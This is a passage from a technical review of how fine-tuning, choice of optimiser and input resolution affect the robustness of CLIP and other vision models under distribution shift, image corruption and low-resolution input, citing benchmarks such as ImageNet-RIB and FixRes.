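These are losses in plain accuracy, so a higher denominator cannot account for them. Accuracy fell on four of the five shifted test sets. It rose on ImageNet-V2 because those photographs are so similar to the originals that most of what the network learned from ImageNet carries over. Without ImageNet-V2, the average loss would be about nine points instead of 5.6, so the average depends heavily on which test sets a paper includes.

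The large drop on ImageNet-A may be partly because the set contains only images that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet misclassified. A CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet's labelled images could learn some of the same mistakes, whereas zero-shot CLIP was not trained on them. ImageNet-R was not filtered this way, yet the drop there is almost as large.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

The result on ImageNet-V2 looks like a pure gain, but effective robustness, which takes clean accuracy into account, fell there too. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted the line that links accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for ordinary models:

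logit(acc₂) = 0.9225 × logit(acc₁) − 0.4896.

Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 61.9% on ImageNet-V2. The trend line for ordinary ImageNet models predicts 55.4% on ImageNet-V2 at that ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness was 6.5 points. Fine-tuning raised its scores to 80.7% on ImageNet and 70.4% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 69.6% at the new ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness fell to 0.8 points. Fine-tuning made CLIP more accurate on ImageNet-V2 but removed nearly all of its advantage over ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

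Andreassen and colleagues tracked this loss epoch by epoch. They mainly studied Big Transfer models, large convolutional networks that Google had pre-trained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21K, or JFT, an internal collection of 300 million images. They fine-tuned these models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and tested them on natural shifts throughout. Effective robustness rose at first, then fell from partway through fine-tuning. By the end, none was left on ImageNet-V2, although some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never showed significant effective robustness.

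During fine-tuning, the Big Transfer model's accuracy under distribution shift kept rising while its effective robustness declined. CLIP, by contrast, lost accuracy on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The difference is probably that CLIP has a working zero-shot classifier before fine-tuning, so its accuracy can fall. A Big Transfer model normally gets a new, untrained classifier, so its accuracy starts near zero on every test set.

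Andreassen and colleagues found much the same pattern whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. Radford and colleagues also got their result with a linear probe, which trains only the last layer. A network can therefore lose effective robustness without any change to its pre-trained features, so feature distortion cannot be the whole explanation.

Forgetting the pre-training task does not seem to fully explain why models lose effective robustness during fine-tuning. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them.

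Larger and more varied pre-training datasets raised the peak, although the benefit levelled off for the largest samples of JFT, possibly because every run had the same number of training steps. Training on ImageNet-1K (the standard ImageNet) after ImageNet-21K and before CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about one point. Andreassen and colleagues deliberately left out artificial corruptions because they considered natural shifts more realistic, so their results don't establish what happens with blur or noise.

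### ImageNet-RIB: fine-tune on one set, test on the others

Most experiments fine-tune on all of ImageNet, but people who adapt a model to their own task usually have far fewer images. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark that is closer to this situation. It uses eight variants of ImageNet: the five in the table above, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing. The last two contain ImageNet's validation photographs, converted by software to look like cartoons or drawings.

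The procedure fine-tunes a network on one of the eight sets and tests it on the other seven. If A_pre(j) is the accuracy on set j before tuning and A_i(j) the accuracy after tuning on set i, the score for that round is

RI_i = (1/7) Σ (A_i(j) − A_pre(j)), summed over all j other than i.

The mean robustness improvement (mRI) is the average of the scores from eight rounds, with each set used once as the training data. It is a difference in percentage points, so a negative value means that accuracy fell.

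The main comparison covers ViT-B/16 networks with different pre-training. All of them had already been trained on ImageNet-1K, so the benchmark measures the effect of a further round of fine-tuning. In the table, "AugReg" marks a recipe with stronger data augmentation and regularisation. The OpenAI network is CLIP, and the LAION-2B network is a CLIP model trained on two billion public image-text pairs. The first and last columns are average accuracies over the eight sets, calculated from Hwang and colleagues' results.

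| Pre-training data | Before | mRI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, AugReg | 42.7 | +1.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1 | −0.1 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet-21K, AugReg | 57.8 | −5.5 | 52.3 |
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 60.6 | −38.0 | 22.6 |
| LAION-2B | 61.5 | −38.1 | 23.4 |

The two networks with the highest accuracy before fine-tuning had the lowest accuracy afterward, roughly half that of the network pretrained only on ImageNet-1K. Chance does not explain this gap, because the LAION-2B result varied by less than a tenth of a point over three repetitions.

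The ImageNet-1K network's gain of 1.3 points is less impressive than it looks, because 0.7 points come from two results on datasets that share some images. Tuning on either ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch raised accuracy on the other by about 20 points. Tuning on ImageNet-R also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and 4.0 points on ImageNet-C.

### Why the strongest starting model can end up weakest

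Hwang and colleagues point out that differences in starting performance do not fully explain why some models lose more than others. The LAION-2B network started only 3.7 points above the ImageNet-21K network with AugReg, but it lost 38.1 points, compared with 5.5 for the ImageNet-21K network.

Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet's validation photographs, which are the same kind of image as those the networks had already trained on. The LAION-2B network then lost 16.2 points on ImageNet-V2 and 32.5 on ImageNet-R, so the problem was not that cartoons and sketches make poor training material. A network that had only become too specialised in ImageNet photographs should still do well on ImageNet-V2. The loss there suggests that the extra training did more general damage.

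The number of training images seems to matter. The LAION-2B network lost the most, 53.7 points, after training on ImageNet-A, which has only 7,500 images. It lost the least, 12.9 points, after training on ImageNet-C, which contains 75 damaged versions of each validation photograph. But size is not the only factor, because the network lost 46.9 points after training on the 50,000 images of ImageNet-Sketch and only 39.4 after training on the much smaller ImageNet-V2. In a more controlled test, Hwang and colleagues trained the LAION-2B CLIP model on subsets of ImageNet with different numbers of images per class. The smaller subsets led to much lower accuracy on the shifted sets and on ImageNet itself.

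They also compared CLIP models with different amounts of pre-training data, this time starting directly from the zero-shot classifier. For ViT-B/32, accuracy fell by an average of 7.3 points with 100 million image-text pairs, 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with two billion. These drops are 19%, 56% and 68% of the starting accuracy, so higher starting accuracy does not fully explain the trend. However, the three networks come from separate training runs and may differ in more than the amount of data.

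This trend seems to conflict with Andreassen and colleagues' finding that more pre-training data raises the peak of effective robustness, but the conflict is limited to models trained on image-text pairs. Andreassen and colleagues' networks learned from labelled images, and Hwang and colleagues saw no collapse in networks of that kind either. For models trained on image-text pairs, the choice of optimiser is decisive.

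An optimiser is the rule that turns each batch of errors into changes to the weights. The main ImageNet-RIB experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, with a learning rate of 0.001. Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001. AdamW, which researchers use more often to fine-tune CLIP, rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the repeat, the LAION-2B network lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still learned the training images almost perfectly.

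The table shows the same comparison for three ViT-B/16 CLIP models that started from their zero-shot classifiers. The figures are average accuracies over the eight sets, and the AdamW figures are calculated from the reported changes.

| Pre-training data | Before tuning | After SGD, 0.001 | After AdamW, 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 48.8 | 16.3 | 47.9 |
| LAION-400M | 50.2 | 19.0 | 48.0 |
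| LAION-2B | 53.5 | 16.1 | 50.9 |

The best of the three models fell to last place with SGD, but with AdamW all three kept their original order and lost less than three points. Hwang and colleagues stress that even with AdamW, the networks pre-trained on OpenAI's data and LAION-2B lose the most points in the main comparison. They are right, but the remaining accuracy matters more when choosing a model. The LAION-2B network in that comparison would finish at about 56.7%. The ImageNet-1K network would stay far behind, because it starts at 42.7% and the networks trained only on ImageNet data changed by less than three points.

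A smaller learning rate was not enough by itself. With SGD, it delayed the damage, but the damage was still large once the network had learned the training set. AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 did even more damage than SGD. One possible explanation is that SGD makes very large changes in the parts of a CLIP network that have large gradients, while AdamW spreads the changes more evenly. Hwang and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism.

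Fine-tuning on a small training set does not always cause a collapse either. Kim and colleagues list results for CLIPood, a method designed to preserve robustness. It trained all 86.7 million weights of CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder on 16 images per ImageNet class. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.3% to 71.6%, and average accuracy on four shifted test sets rose by about one percentage point. The collapse in ImageNet-RIB is therefore best seen as a warning about particular training settings, and is only weak evidence that strong pre-training is a disadvantage.

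### Full fine-tuning compared with lighter methods

In their main comparison, Hwang and colleagues tested several tuning methods, all under the settings that caused the collapse. Two of the methods in the table, EWC and LwF, come from research on continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for the earlier task, and LwF trains the network to keep its outputs similar to those it gave before tuning. WiSE-FT averages the weights from before and after tuning. The last column gives the LAION-2B network's accuracy on ImageNet-R after training on ImageNet-R. Its accuracy before that training was 68.8%.

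| Method | mRI, ImageNet-1K with AugReg | mRI, LAION-2B | LAION-2B accuracy on its training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −38.1 | 99.8 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −2.0 | 88.4 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −3.6 | 79.8 |
| EWC | +2.8 | −12.5 | 89.3 |
| LwF | +3.1 | −33.9 | 99.8 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | −21.6 | 87.6 |

For the LAION-2B network, linear probing was the safest method, and it still learned a good deal from the training images. LoRA was nearly as safe but learned less. For the ImageNet-1K network, however, the methods that limited or averaged the weight changes did best, and full fine-tuning did slightly better than linear probing or LoRA.

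LoRA's good results did not extend to CLIP models with a zero-shot classifier, where it was the worst method for ViT-B/16. The LAION-2B model lost 52.5 of its 53.5 points with LoRA, which left it close to random guessing, compared with a loss of 37.4 points with full fine-tuning. Training only a small number of weights evidently does not protect a model if the training itself goes wrong.

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven tuning strategies on images from six domains, including ordinary photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Full fine-tuning had the highest robustness score on other domains, at 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, at 61%. The other strategies performed about as well as full fine-tuning. This ranking reverses the LAION-2B results but agrees with those for the ImageNet-1K network. The paper also measures something different, because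 it compares networks after tuning rather than how far each one has moved from its zero-shot accuracy. A fixed encoder can preserve a model's pretrained abilities and still be a poor basis for a new task in an unfamiliar style.

Kim and colleagues tested adapters, small trainable modules inserted into an otherwise frozen CLIP ViT-B/32. Two existing designs both reached 77.2% on ImageNet and averaged 48.3% and 48.5% under natural shifts, almost the same as zero-shot CLIP's 48.7%. Full fine-tuning reached 75.9% on ImageNet and 44.2% under shift. The adapters trained fewer weights than full fine-tuning, but they also used a different objective, the image-text matching from CLIP's pre-training. This objective could account for much of their advantage. For ViT-B/16, full fine-tuning with it gave 60.2% under shift, compared with 58.4% for zero-shot CLIP and 52.8% for ordinary full fine-tuning.

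### Corrupted and degraded images

Almost all the losses described so far are on unfamiliar styles, viewpoints and objects. Hwang and colleagues' results also allow a comparison on ImageNet-C before and after fine-tuning, although they do not make it. One of their tables gives zero-shot results for two ViT-B/16 CLIP models, and another gives results for versions of the same models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Relative robustness in the table refers to ImageNet-C, and all figures are percentages.

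| Measure | OpenAI, zero-shot | OpenAI, fine-tuned | LAION-2B, zero-shot | LAION-2B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.4 | 85.3 | 70.2 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.2 | 62.6 | 43.0 | 63.0 |
| Relative robustness | 59.3 | 73.4 | 61.3 | 73.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.5 | 65.9 | 80.6 | 68.8 |

After fine-tuning, accuracy on corrupted images rose by 24.4 points for the OpenAI model and 20.0 for the LAION-2B model. Relative robustness also rose, even though it is divided by clean accuracy, which had also risen sharply. The same models showed the usual loss of accuracy on unfamiliar styles, dropping 7.6 and 11.8 points respectively on ImageNet-R.

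Some of the gain may come from the data augmentation used to train the fine-tuned versions, since augmentation often includes changes that resemble the corruptions in the test. Hwang and colleagues use this resemblance to explain why their ImageNet-21K network with AugReg does better on ImageNet-C than the LAION-2B network. The zero-shot scores may also be a little low, since Kim and colleagues report 68.3% on ImageNet for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, 3.9 points more than Hwang and colleagues report. That difference could not explain a gain of over 20 points on ImageNet-C.

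The result makes sense if CLIP's unusual robustness never extended to corruptions. Hwang and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/32 trained only on ImageNet-1K, with 73.7% clean accuracy. It scored 48.8% on ImageNet-C, while the zero-shot LAION-2B CLIP model, with 70.2% clean accuracy, scored 43.0%. On ImageNet-R, the ImageNet-only model scored 36.6% and the zero-shot model 80.6%. Zero-shot CLIP therefore has a large lead on artistic renditions, which fine-tuning can erode, but no apparent lead on corrupted photographs.

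Other tests of zero-shot CLIP had similar results. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP less stable than standard ImageNet models on ImageNet-P, which measures how often a model's answer changes as a small disturbance gradually alters an image. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that even the mildest level of most corruptions noticeably lowered CLIP's accuracy.

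An average over ImageNet-C can still hide a loss on the corruptions that matter most for degraded images. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) breaks down zero-shot CLIP's accuracy by corruption:

- noise: 13.0% for Gaussian, 14.4% for shot and 13.7% for impulse noise
- blur: 24.1% for defocus, 15.8% for frosted glass, 25.0% for motion and 26.6% for zoom
- lost detail: 33.0% for pixelation and 33.5% for JPEG compression

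The average over these nine is 22.1%, compared with 31.1% for the other six, which include fog and brightness. The overall average of 25.7% is well below the 38.2% in Hwang and colleagues' table, so the two tests probably differ in severity or in the version of CLIP. The scores on noise and blur could rise a lot, but without matching scores for a fine-tuned version, it is unclear whether the improvement occurred there. Hwang and colleagues publish results by corruption, but for networks that had already trained on ImageNet, so those results do not provide the missing comparison.

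Further tuning on a small set had the opposite effect. Hwang and colleagues trained the already fine-tuned networks on ImageNet's validation photographs, the originals of the damaged images in ImageNet-C. Accuracy on ImageNet-C then fell by 16.9 points for the OpenAI network and 21.2 for LAION-2B, even though the networks classified 99.9% of the clean photographs correctly. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points for the ImageNet-1K network with AugReg, but that could simply be because it had now trained on the originals.

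The large losses came from the SGD settings that also caused the collapse on other sets, so they are not good evidence that fine-tuning especially harms accuracy on corrupted images. The same caution applies to an experiment closer to everyday use, in which Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 models to distinguish 196 types of car. The LAION-2B model's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 2.9% on ImageNet-C, but it also fell from 66.6% to 6.8% on clean ImageNet photographs, so the model had lost most of its ability to recognise ordinary objects even in clear images.

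The ImageNet-1K network did not collapse, so its results are more informative. Before tuning, it scored 79.2% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNet-C, a ratio of 70.7%. The table gives its scores after full fine-tuning on each of the five sets that do not reuse ImageNet's validation photographs.

| Tuned on | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 78.4 | 57.4 | 73.2 |
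| ImageNet-A | 72.9 | 53.5 | 73.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 69.8 | 52.0 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 75.7 | 53.8 | 71.1 |
| ObjectNet | 74.4 | 52.3 | 70.3 |

Accuracy on corrupted images fell by two to four points in four of the five cases, but accuracy on clean images fell more, so relative robustness (the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy) mostly went up. Training on ImageNet-R left the network with the lowest accuracy on both clean and corrupted images, even though it gave the highest ratio.

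None of these experiments reproduces LR0.FM's combination of tuning on captioned photographs and testing on very small images. But the two CLIP models both gained at least 20 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C after training on ImageNet, so fine-tuning does not always make vision models worse at degraded images.

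## Experiments that change the input resolution

Several experiments change the input size of one architecture and keep the rest nearly constant, unlike comparisons of released models. The largest effect in these experiments comes from a mismatch between training and test images. A ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel images loses 22 points of ImageNet accuracy on 96-pixel images, and training the same architecture at 96 pixels recovers 16 of those points. The loss that Pathak and colleagues attribute to larger inputs is much smaller, one or two points for the CLIP pair, and their explanation fits only part of the evidence.

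### Training size, test size and enlargement

"Higher input resolution" can refer to any of these changes:

- training at a larger input, so that the weights adjust to larger pictures
- testing at a larger input, with weights that learned from smaller pictures
- enlarging an image that has no more detail to show, which happens whenever the source is smaller than the input

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, from Facebook AI Research, reports results for ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet at several image sizes. Each network was tested at several other sizes, with no adjustment in between. The test images were ordinary photographs resized to the test size. The table gives accuracy in percent for some combinations of training and test size.

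| Test size | Trained at 64 px | Trained at 128 px | Trained at 224 px | Trained at 384 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 px | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 px | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 px | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 px | 42.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 px | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 px | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |

Each row shows how training size affects accuracy on the same test images. On 128-pixel test images, accuracy drops from 73.3% to 48.0% as the training size grows from 128 to 384. Each column shows how test size affects the accuracy of one trained network. The network trained at 224 pixels is most accurate when tested at 288, and it is still more accurate at 384 than at 224.

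However, the grid doesn't show the effect of enlarging a tiny image to fill a large input. When a network processes a 64-pixel image at 64 pixels, the objects are small and have little detail. LR0.FM enlarges every image to the network's input size, so the objects keep their usual size and lose only detail.

### Patch arithmetic for a 16-pixel image

Pathak and colleagues suspect that a larger input hurts because the software has to interpolate more to fill it. For a vision transformer, simple arithmetic makes this concrete. If the source is S pixels wide, the input R pixels wide and each patch P pixels wide, then one patch covers

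(P × S / R)²

source pixels. Take a 16×16 image and 14-pixel patches. At 224 pixels the network cuts the enlarged image into 256 patches, and each covers exactly one source pixel. At 336 pixels there are 576 patches, and each covers 0.44 of a source pixel.

After interpolation, these patches are smooth gradients, and adjacent ones look much alike. The first layer learned to respond to edges and textures within a patch, but these patches contain almost none. At 336 pixels, the network must also combine more than twice as many of these nearly featureless patches. This plausibly does some harm.

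If the number of source pixels per patch were the only cause, networks with larger patches should be more robust. Comparing models in the CLIP family tests this prediction. The last column gives relative robustness at 16 pixels, as a percentage averaged over the 15 data sets.

| CLIP network | Input size | Patches | Source pixels per patch | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 224 px | 49 | 5.22 | 19.4 |
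| ViT-B/16 | 224 px | 196 | 1.31 | 21.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 px | 256 | 1.00 | 25.7 |
| ViT-L/14, larger input | 336 px | 576 | 0.44 | 24.4 |

ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of parameters and the same training data. Each ViT-B/32 patch covers four times as many source pixels, yet the model is slightly less robust. Clean accuracy doesn't explain this. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, ViT-B/32 scored about five points lower on clean ImageNet photographs, which should have raised its ratio of degraded to clean accuracy.

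Another pair of scores is stronger evidence that the total detail in the image matters far more than how the patches divide it up. ViT-B/32 on a 16-pixel image and ViT-B/16 on a 32-pixel image both get 5.2 source pixels per patch, but their relative robustness is 19.4% and 53.0%, respectively.

This check is limited because ViT-B/32 processes a quarter as many patches, and doing so much less computation per image could cancel out a benefit from larger patches. Both networks also receive the same picture, enlarged 14 times in each direction, while the 336-pixel network receives one enlarged 21 times. So source pixels per patch cannot be the whole cause, but a 21-fold enlargement may look less like the network's training images than a 14-fold one does.

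### Larger patches and image corruptions

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) found in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* that larger patches clearly reduced error on ImageNet-C. They replaced the first layers of four convolutional designs with a layer that cuts the image into patches, as a vision transformer does. They kept the input at 224 pixels, trained all networks with the same recipe, and added layers to keep the amount of computation about equal. The table gives error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, and accuracy on clean ImageNet.

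| Design | ImageNet-C error, 4 px patches | 8 px | 16 px | Clean accuracy, 4 px patches | 16 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-DW | 51.2 | 47.6 | 44.3 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| ResNet-Inverted-DW | 48.8 | 45.4 | 42.5 | 80.2 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-Up-Inverted-DW | 48.9 | 46.3 | 43.9 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-Down-Inverted-DW | 48.6 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 79.8 | 78.0 |

Increasing the patch size from 4 to 16 pixels lowered ImageNet-C error by about five to seven points and clean accuracy by one to two points. With a larger input and the same patch size, each patch covers less of the scene, as a smaller patch would. A 14-pixel patch at 336 pixels covers as much as a 9.3-pixel patch at 224. If the pattern holds for transformers, raising the input size should improve clean accuracy and lower accuracy on corrupted images, much as LR0.FM reports.

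A coarser grid alone does not explain the benefit. Wang, Bai and colleagues also tried a stack of small overlapping filters that shrinks the image by the same factor of 16. Accuracy on clean images was higher than with 16-pixel patches, but the ImageNet-C error was also three to five points higher.

The CLIP networks showed no such benefit from larger patches, possibly because their test images were degraded differently. ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise, and a layer that combines 256 pixels at once can average out noise better than one that combines 16. A shrunken image has little noise to average out. The two comparisons also cover different patch widths, 4 to 16 pixels in one and 16 to 32 in the other.

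### Apparent object size

The ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels did best when tested at 288, and *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* traces this to how software prepares the images. In training, the software picks a random region covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and resizes it to 224×224 pixels. In testing, it shrinks the whole photograph until the shorter side is 256 pixels and cuts out the central 224×224. Objects therefore look larger in the training images than in the test images.

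For a square photograph, let σ be the width of the random region as a fraction of the photograph's width. Then

object size in testing / object size in training = σ × 256/224.

The ratio σ of an object's size in testing to its size in training ranges from 0.28 to 1. It averages about 0.80, so an object that is 100 pixels tall in training would typically be 80 pixels tall in testing. To correct this, the test image should be 1/0.80 = 1.25 times as large, or 280 pixels instead of 224. The best of the tested sizes was 288, close to the prediction.

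A control experiment supports this account. The researchers retrained ResNet-50 with random crops of a fixed size, which removes most of the zoom. The network trained this way at 224 pixels gained at most 0.6 points from a larger test input, at 256 pixels, and had lost 2.9 points by 384. With the usual random regions, it gained 1.4 points at 288 and was still 0.7 points ahead at 384.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) also tested this idea in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, by training a ResNet-18 on 224-pixel and 96-pixel versions of the images together. This made the average object in training smaller than with training at 224 alone, and so closer to its size in testing at 224. Accuracy at 224 rose from 71.0% to 72.6%. Compared with training at 96 alone, the average object was larger, which increased the mismatch with testing at 96, and accuracy at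 96 fell from 62.6% to 61.8%.

### Brief fine-tuning at the test size

Changing the test resolution also changes the values that reach the classifier. Just before the classifier, ResNet-50 averages each feature over a grid of positions. The grid is 7×7 for a 224-pixel image, 14×14 at 448 pixels and 2×2 at 64. Averages over four positions are more extreme than averages over 49. At 64 pixels, 29.8% of the averages are zero, compared with 0.5% at 224, so the classifier receives values unlike those it was trained on.

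The paper's remedy, FixRes, fine-tunes only the classifier and the last normalisation layer, using the original training images at the test size. At 384 pixels, this raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%, compared with 78.2% for a ResNet-50 trained at 384 from the start. For ordinary photographs, a network can therefore get the benefit of a larger input without training all its weights at that size. Rescaling the averaged features to match their old distribution did not help, so the classifier evidently has to relearn more than the range of its inputs.

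The gains were similar for larger networks. The accuracy of a ResNeXt-101 trained at 224 pixels rose from 85.4% to 86.4% at 320, and that of a PNASNet-5 trained at 331 rose from 82.7% to 83.7% at 480. A similar gain on clean images would explain nearly all of the 336-pixel CLIP's deficit in relative robustness at 128 and 64 pixels, but not at 16.

A larger input should help most with small objects in sharp photographs. An object that fills a tenth of the picture's width spans 22 pixels when the input is 224 pixels wide and 32 when it is 320. FixRes improved accuracy on all seven specialised data sets in the paper, with gains from 0.2 points on pets to 1.3 points on iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. The large gain on iNaturalist fits the idea that small objects benefit most, since the paper describes the subjects in a later edition as ranging from close-ups to barely distinguishable.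 But iNaturalist also had the most room to improve, with the lowest starting accuracy (74.1%). FixRes removed a larger share of the errors on flowers than on iNaturalist.

### What this implies for poor sources

FixRes did not test degraded images, so applying its findings to them is an inference. Enlarging a small image adds no detail, but it makes objects the size the network was trained to recognize. This should help, and a rough comparison across two studies suggests that it does. The ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels kept 38% of its accuracy on 64-pixel images that were not enlarged, and 85% on 128-pixel images. In LR0.FM, which first enlarged the images to 224 pixels, CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 70% at 64 pixels and 93% at 128. The two networks were trained differently and scored on different test sets, but the gap at 64 pixels is large.

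So interpolation up to the network's usual input size probably does more good than harm. Yet the 336-pixel CLIP does slightly worse than the 224-pixel one when each receives images enlarged to its own usual size. The 336-pixel network trained for an extra epoch at that resolution, so a mismatch in object size is unlikely to be the cause. During that epoch, it also learned to use the finer detail in 336-pixel photographs, which a 16-pixel source lacks. If this explains the gap, the extra epoch should improve accuracy on sharp images and slightly reduce it on poor ones.

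This is close to the explanation that Pathak and colleagues offer, but the two lead to different predictions. If interpolation itself causes the problem, a network with a 336-pixel input should do worse on tiny images however it was trained. If the cause is a mismatch in detail, training the network on tiny images enlarged to 336 pixels should remove most of the deficit.

Random cropping gives some networks a little training on enlarged images. A region covering 8% of a 500×375 photograph is about 122 pixels wide, so the software enlarges it 1.8 times to fill a 224-pixel input. A 16-pixel image needs a much larger enlargement, 14 times. CLIP's training may have included even less enlargement than random cropping provides, because it did not vary the scale of the images.

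Fine-tuning only the last layers recovers only part of the accuracy lost at small sizes. At 64 pixels, it raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels from 29.4% to 41.7%, compared with 63.2% for a network trained at 64 pixels. Most of what a network needs for small images is evidently in its earlier layers.

### Training at the matching size

Training a separate network for each image size separates the accuracy lost to a mismatch between training and test sizes from the loss that remains when the sizes match. Wang, Sun and colleagues did this for three convolutional networks on ImageNet. The figures are accuracies in percent.

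| Network | Trained and tested at 224 px | Trained at 224 px, tested at 96 px | Trained and tested at 96 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.0 | 42.5 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.1 | 54.9 | 70.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 72.1 | 43.9 | 62.6 |

For all three networks, matched training recovers 66% to 71% of the lost accuracy. Missing detail accounts for at most the remaining six to ten points, because a network also does less than a fifth as much computation at 96 pixels, which may explain some of the drop. As in the ResNet-50 grid, the small images are not enlarged before they enter the network, so the mismatch between training and test images includes object size as well as detail.

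Some images are easier to classify at a smaller input size. The separately trained ResNet-18 networks classified 5.2% of the validation images correctly at 96 pixels but incorrectly at 192, and 12.5% correctly at 192 but incorrectly at 96. Some of this is chance, because two separately trained networks always disagree on some images. But a single network trained on all five sizes at once still classified 3.8% of the images correctly at 96 pixels and incorrectly at 192.

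The mismatch was more pronounced in a practical task. Molina, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Resolution Analysis for Landfill Waste Classification*, trained ResNet-50 networks to detect illegal landfills in aerial photographs. They trained one network at each image size and also tested the 256-pixel network on all the smaller sizes. They then used super-resolution software, which adds artificial detail, to enlarge the small images back to 256 pixels before the 256-pixel network classified them. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of landfills found with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

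| Image size | Trained at that size | Trained at 256 px | Trained at 256 px, with super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 px | 0.86 | 0.84 | – |
| 128 px | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 64 px | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 32 px | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 16 px | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 8 px | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

At 32 pixels, where one pixel covers at least six metres of ground, the network trained at that size scored 0.79, only slightly less than at full size. The network trained at 256 pixels scored 0.20 and found about one landfill in nine. The 32-pixel images still contained most of the information the task needs, but the network trained on sharp images could not use it. At 16 and 8 pixels, the 256-pixel network never predicted a landfill.

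The paper does not make clear whether the software enlarged the small images to 256 pixels before testing them without super-resolution. If it did, the experiment measures a mismatch in detail, as in LR0.FM; otherwise the mismatch also includes object size. The two scores at 256 pixels should be the same but differ by 0.02, so small differences elsewhere in the table are weak evidence. The gap at 32 pixels is far too large for such a discrepancy to explain.

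Molina and colleagues conclude that super-resolution improves classification of low-resolution images, but the other measures in their results contradict this. At 32 pixels, the network with super-resolution found 99% of the landfills, but 59% of the images it flagged as landfills were not. Only a third of the test images show waste, so labeling every image a landfill would give an F1 score of 0.50. Accuracy was 52%, worse than the 67% from never reporting a landfill. At 128 pixels, super-resolution cut accuracy from 86% to 49%. Choosing a better decision threshold for each size raised accuracy to between 65% and 67%, about the same as never reporting a landfill.

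Using super-resolution software to add sharper-looking detail to a 256-pixel input did not make the images suitable for a network trained on real 256-pixel photographs. A mismatch with the training photographs would explain this better than the smoothness of interpolated images alone, although errors by the software could also be responsible.

### Untested combinations

None of these experiments tested one architecture on ImageNet-C at both 224 and 384 pixels, which would be the most direct check of how resolution affects robustness to noise, blur and compression. They also didn't include DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, two newer families of vision foundation models, though relevant results for either may exist elsewhere.

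Comparing input resolutions on ImageNet-C would require careful interpretation, because Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute its images at 224×224 pixels. A network with a 384-pixel input would receive enlarged copies, with almost three times as many patches but no added detail. If its accuracy dropped, the enlargement could be the cause, rather than greater sensitivity to corruption. Applying the corruptions to the original photographs at each input size would avoid the enlargement, but the blur strength would then have to scale with the image to keep the test equally hard.

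## Tests on multimodal models that read images at variable resolution

The networks tested so far each have one input size, whereas multimodal language models often adjust the number of patches to the size of the image. In *Res-Bench*, the two models that work this way did worse on the smallest images than two of the three models that cut images into tiles, but they generally did better on large ones. Text reading, which needs fine detail, accounts for much of the effect of image size. Multimodal training is also a kind of fine-tuning, and one study found evidence that it makes visual information harder to extract inside the language model. The study tested only clean images, so the effect on robustness is still unknown.

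### From image to answer

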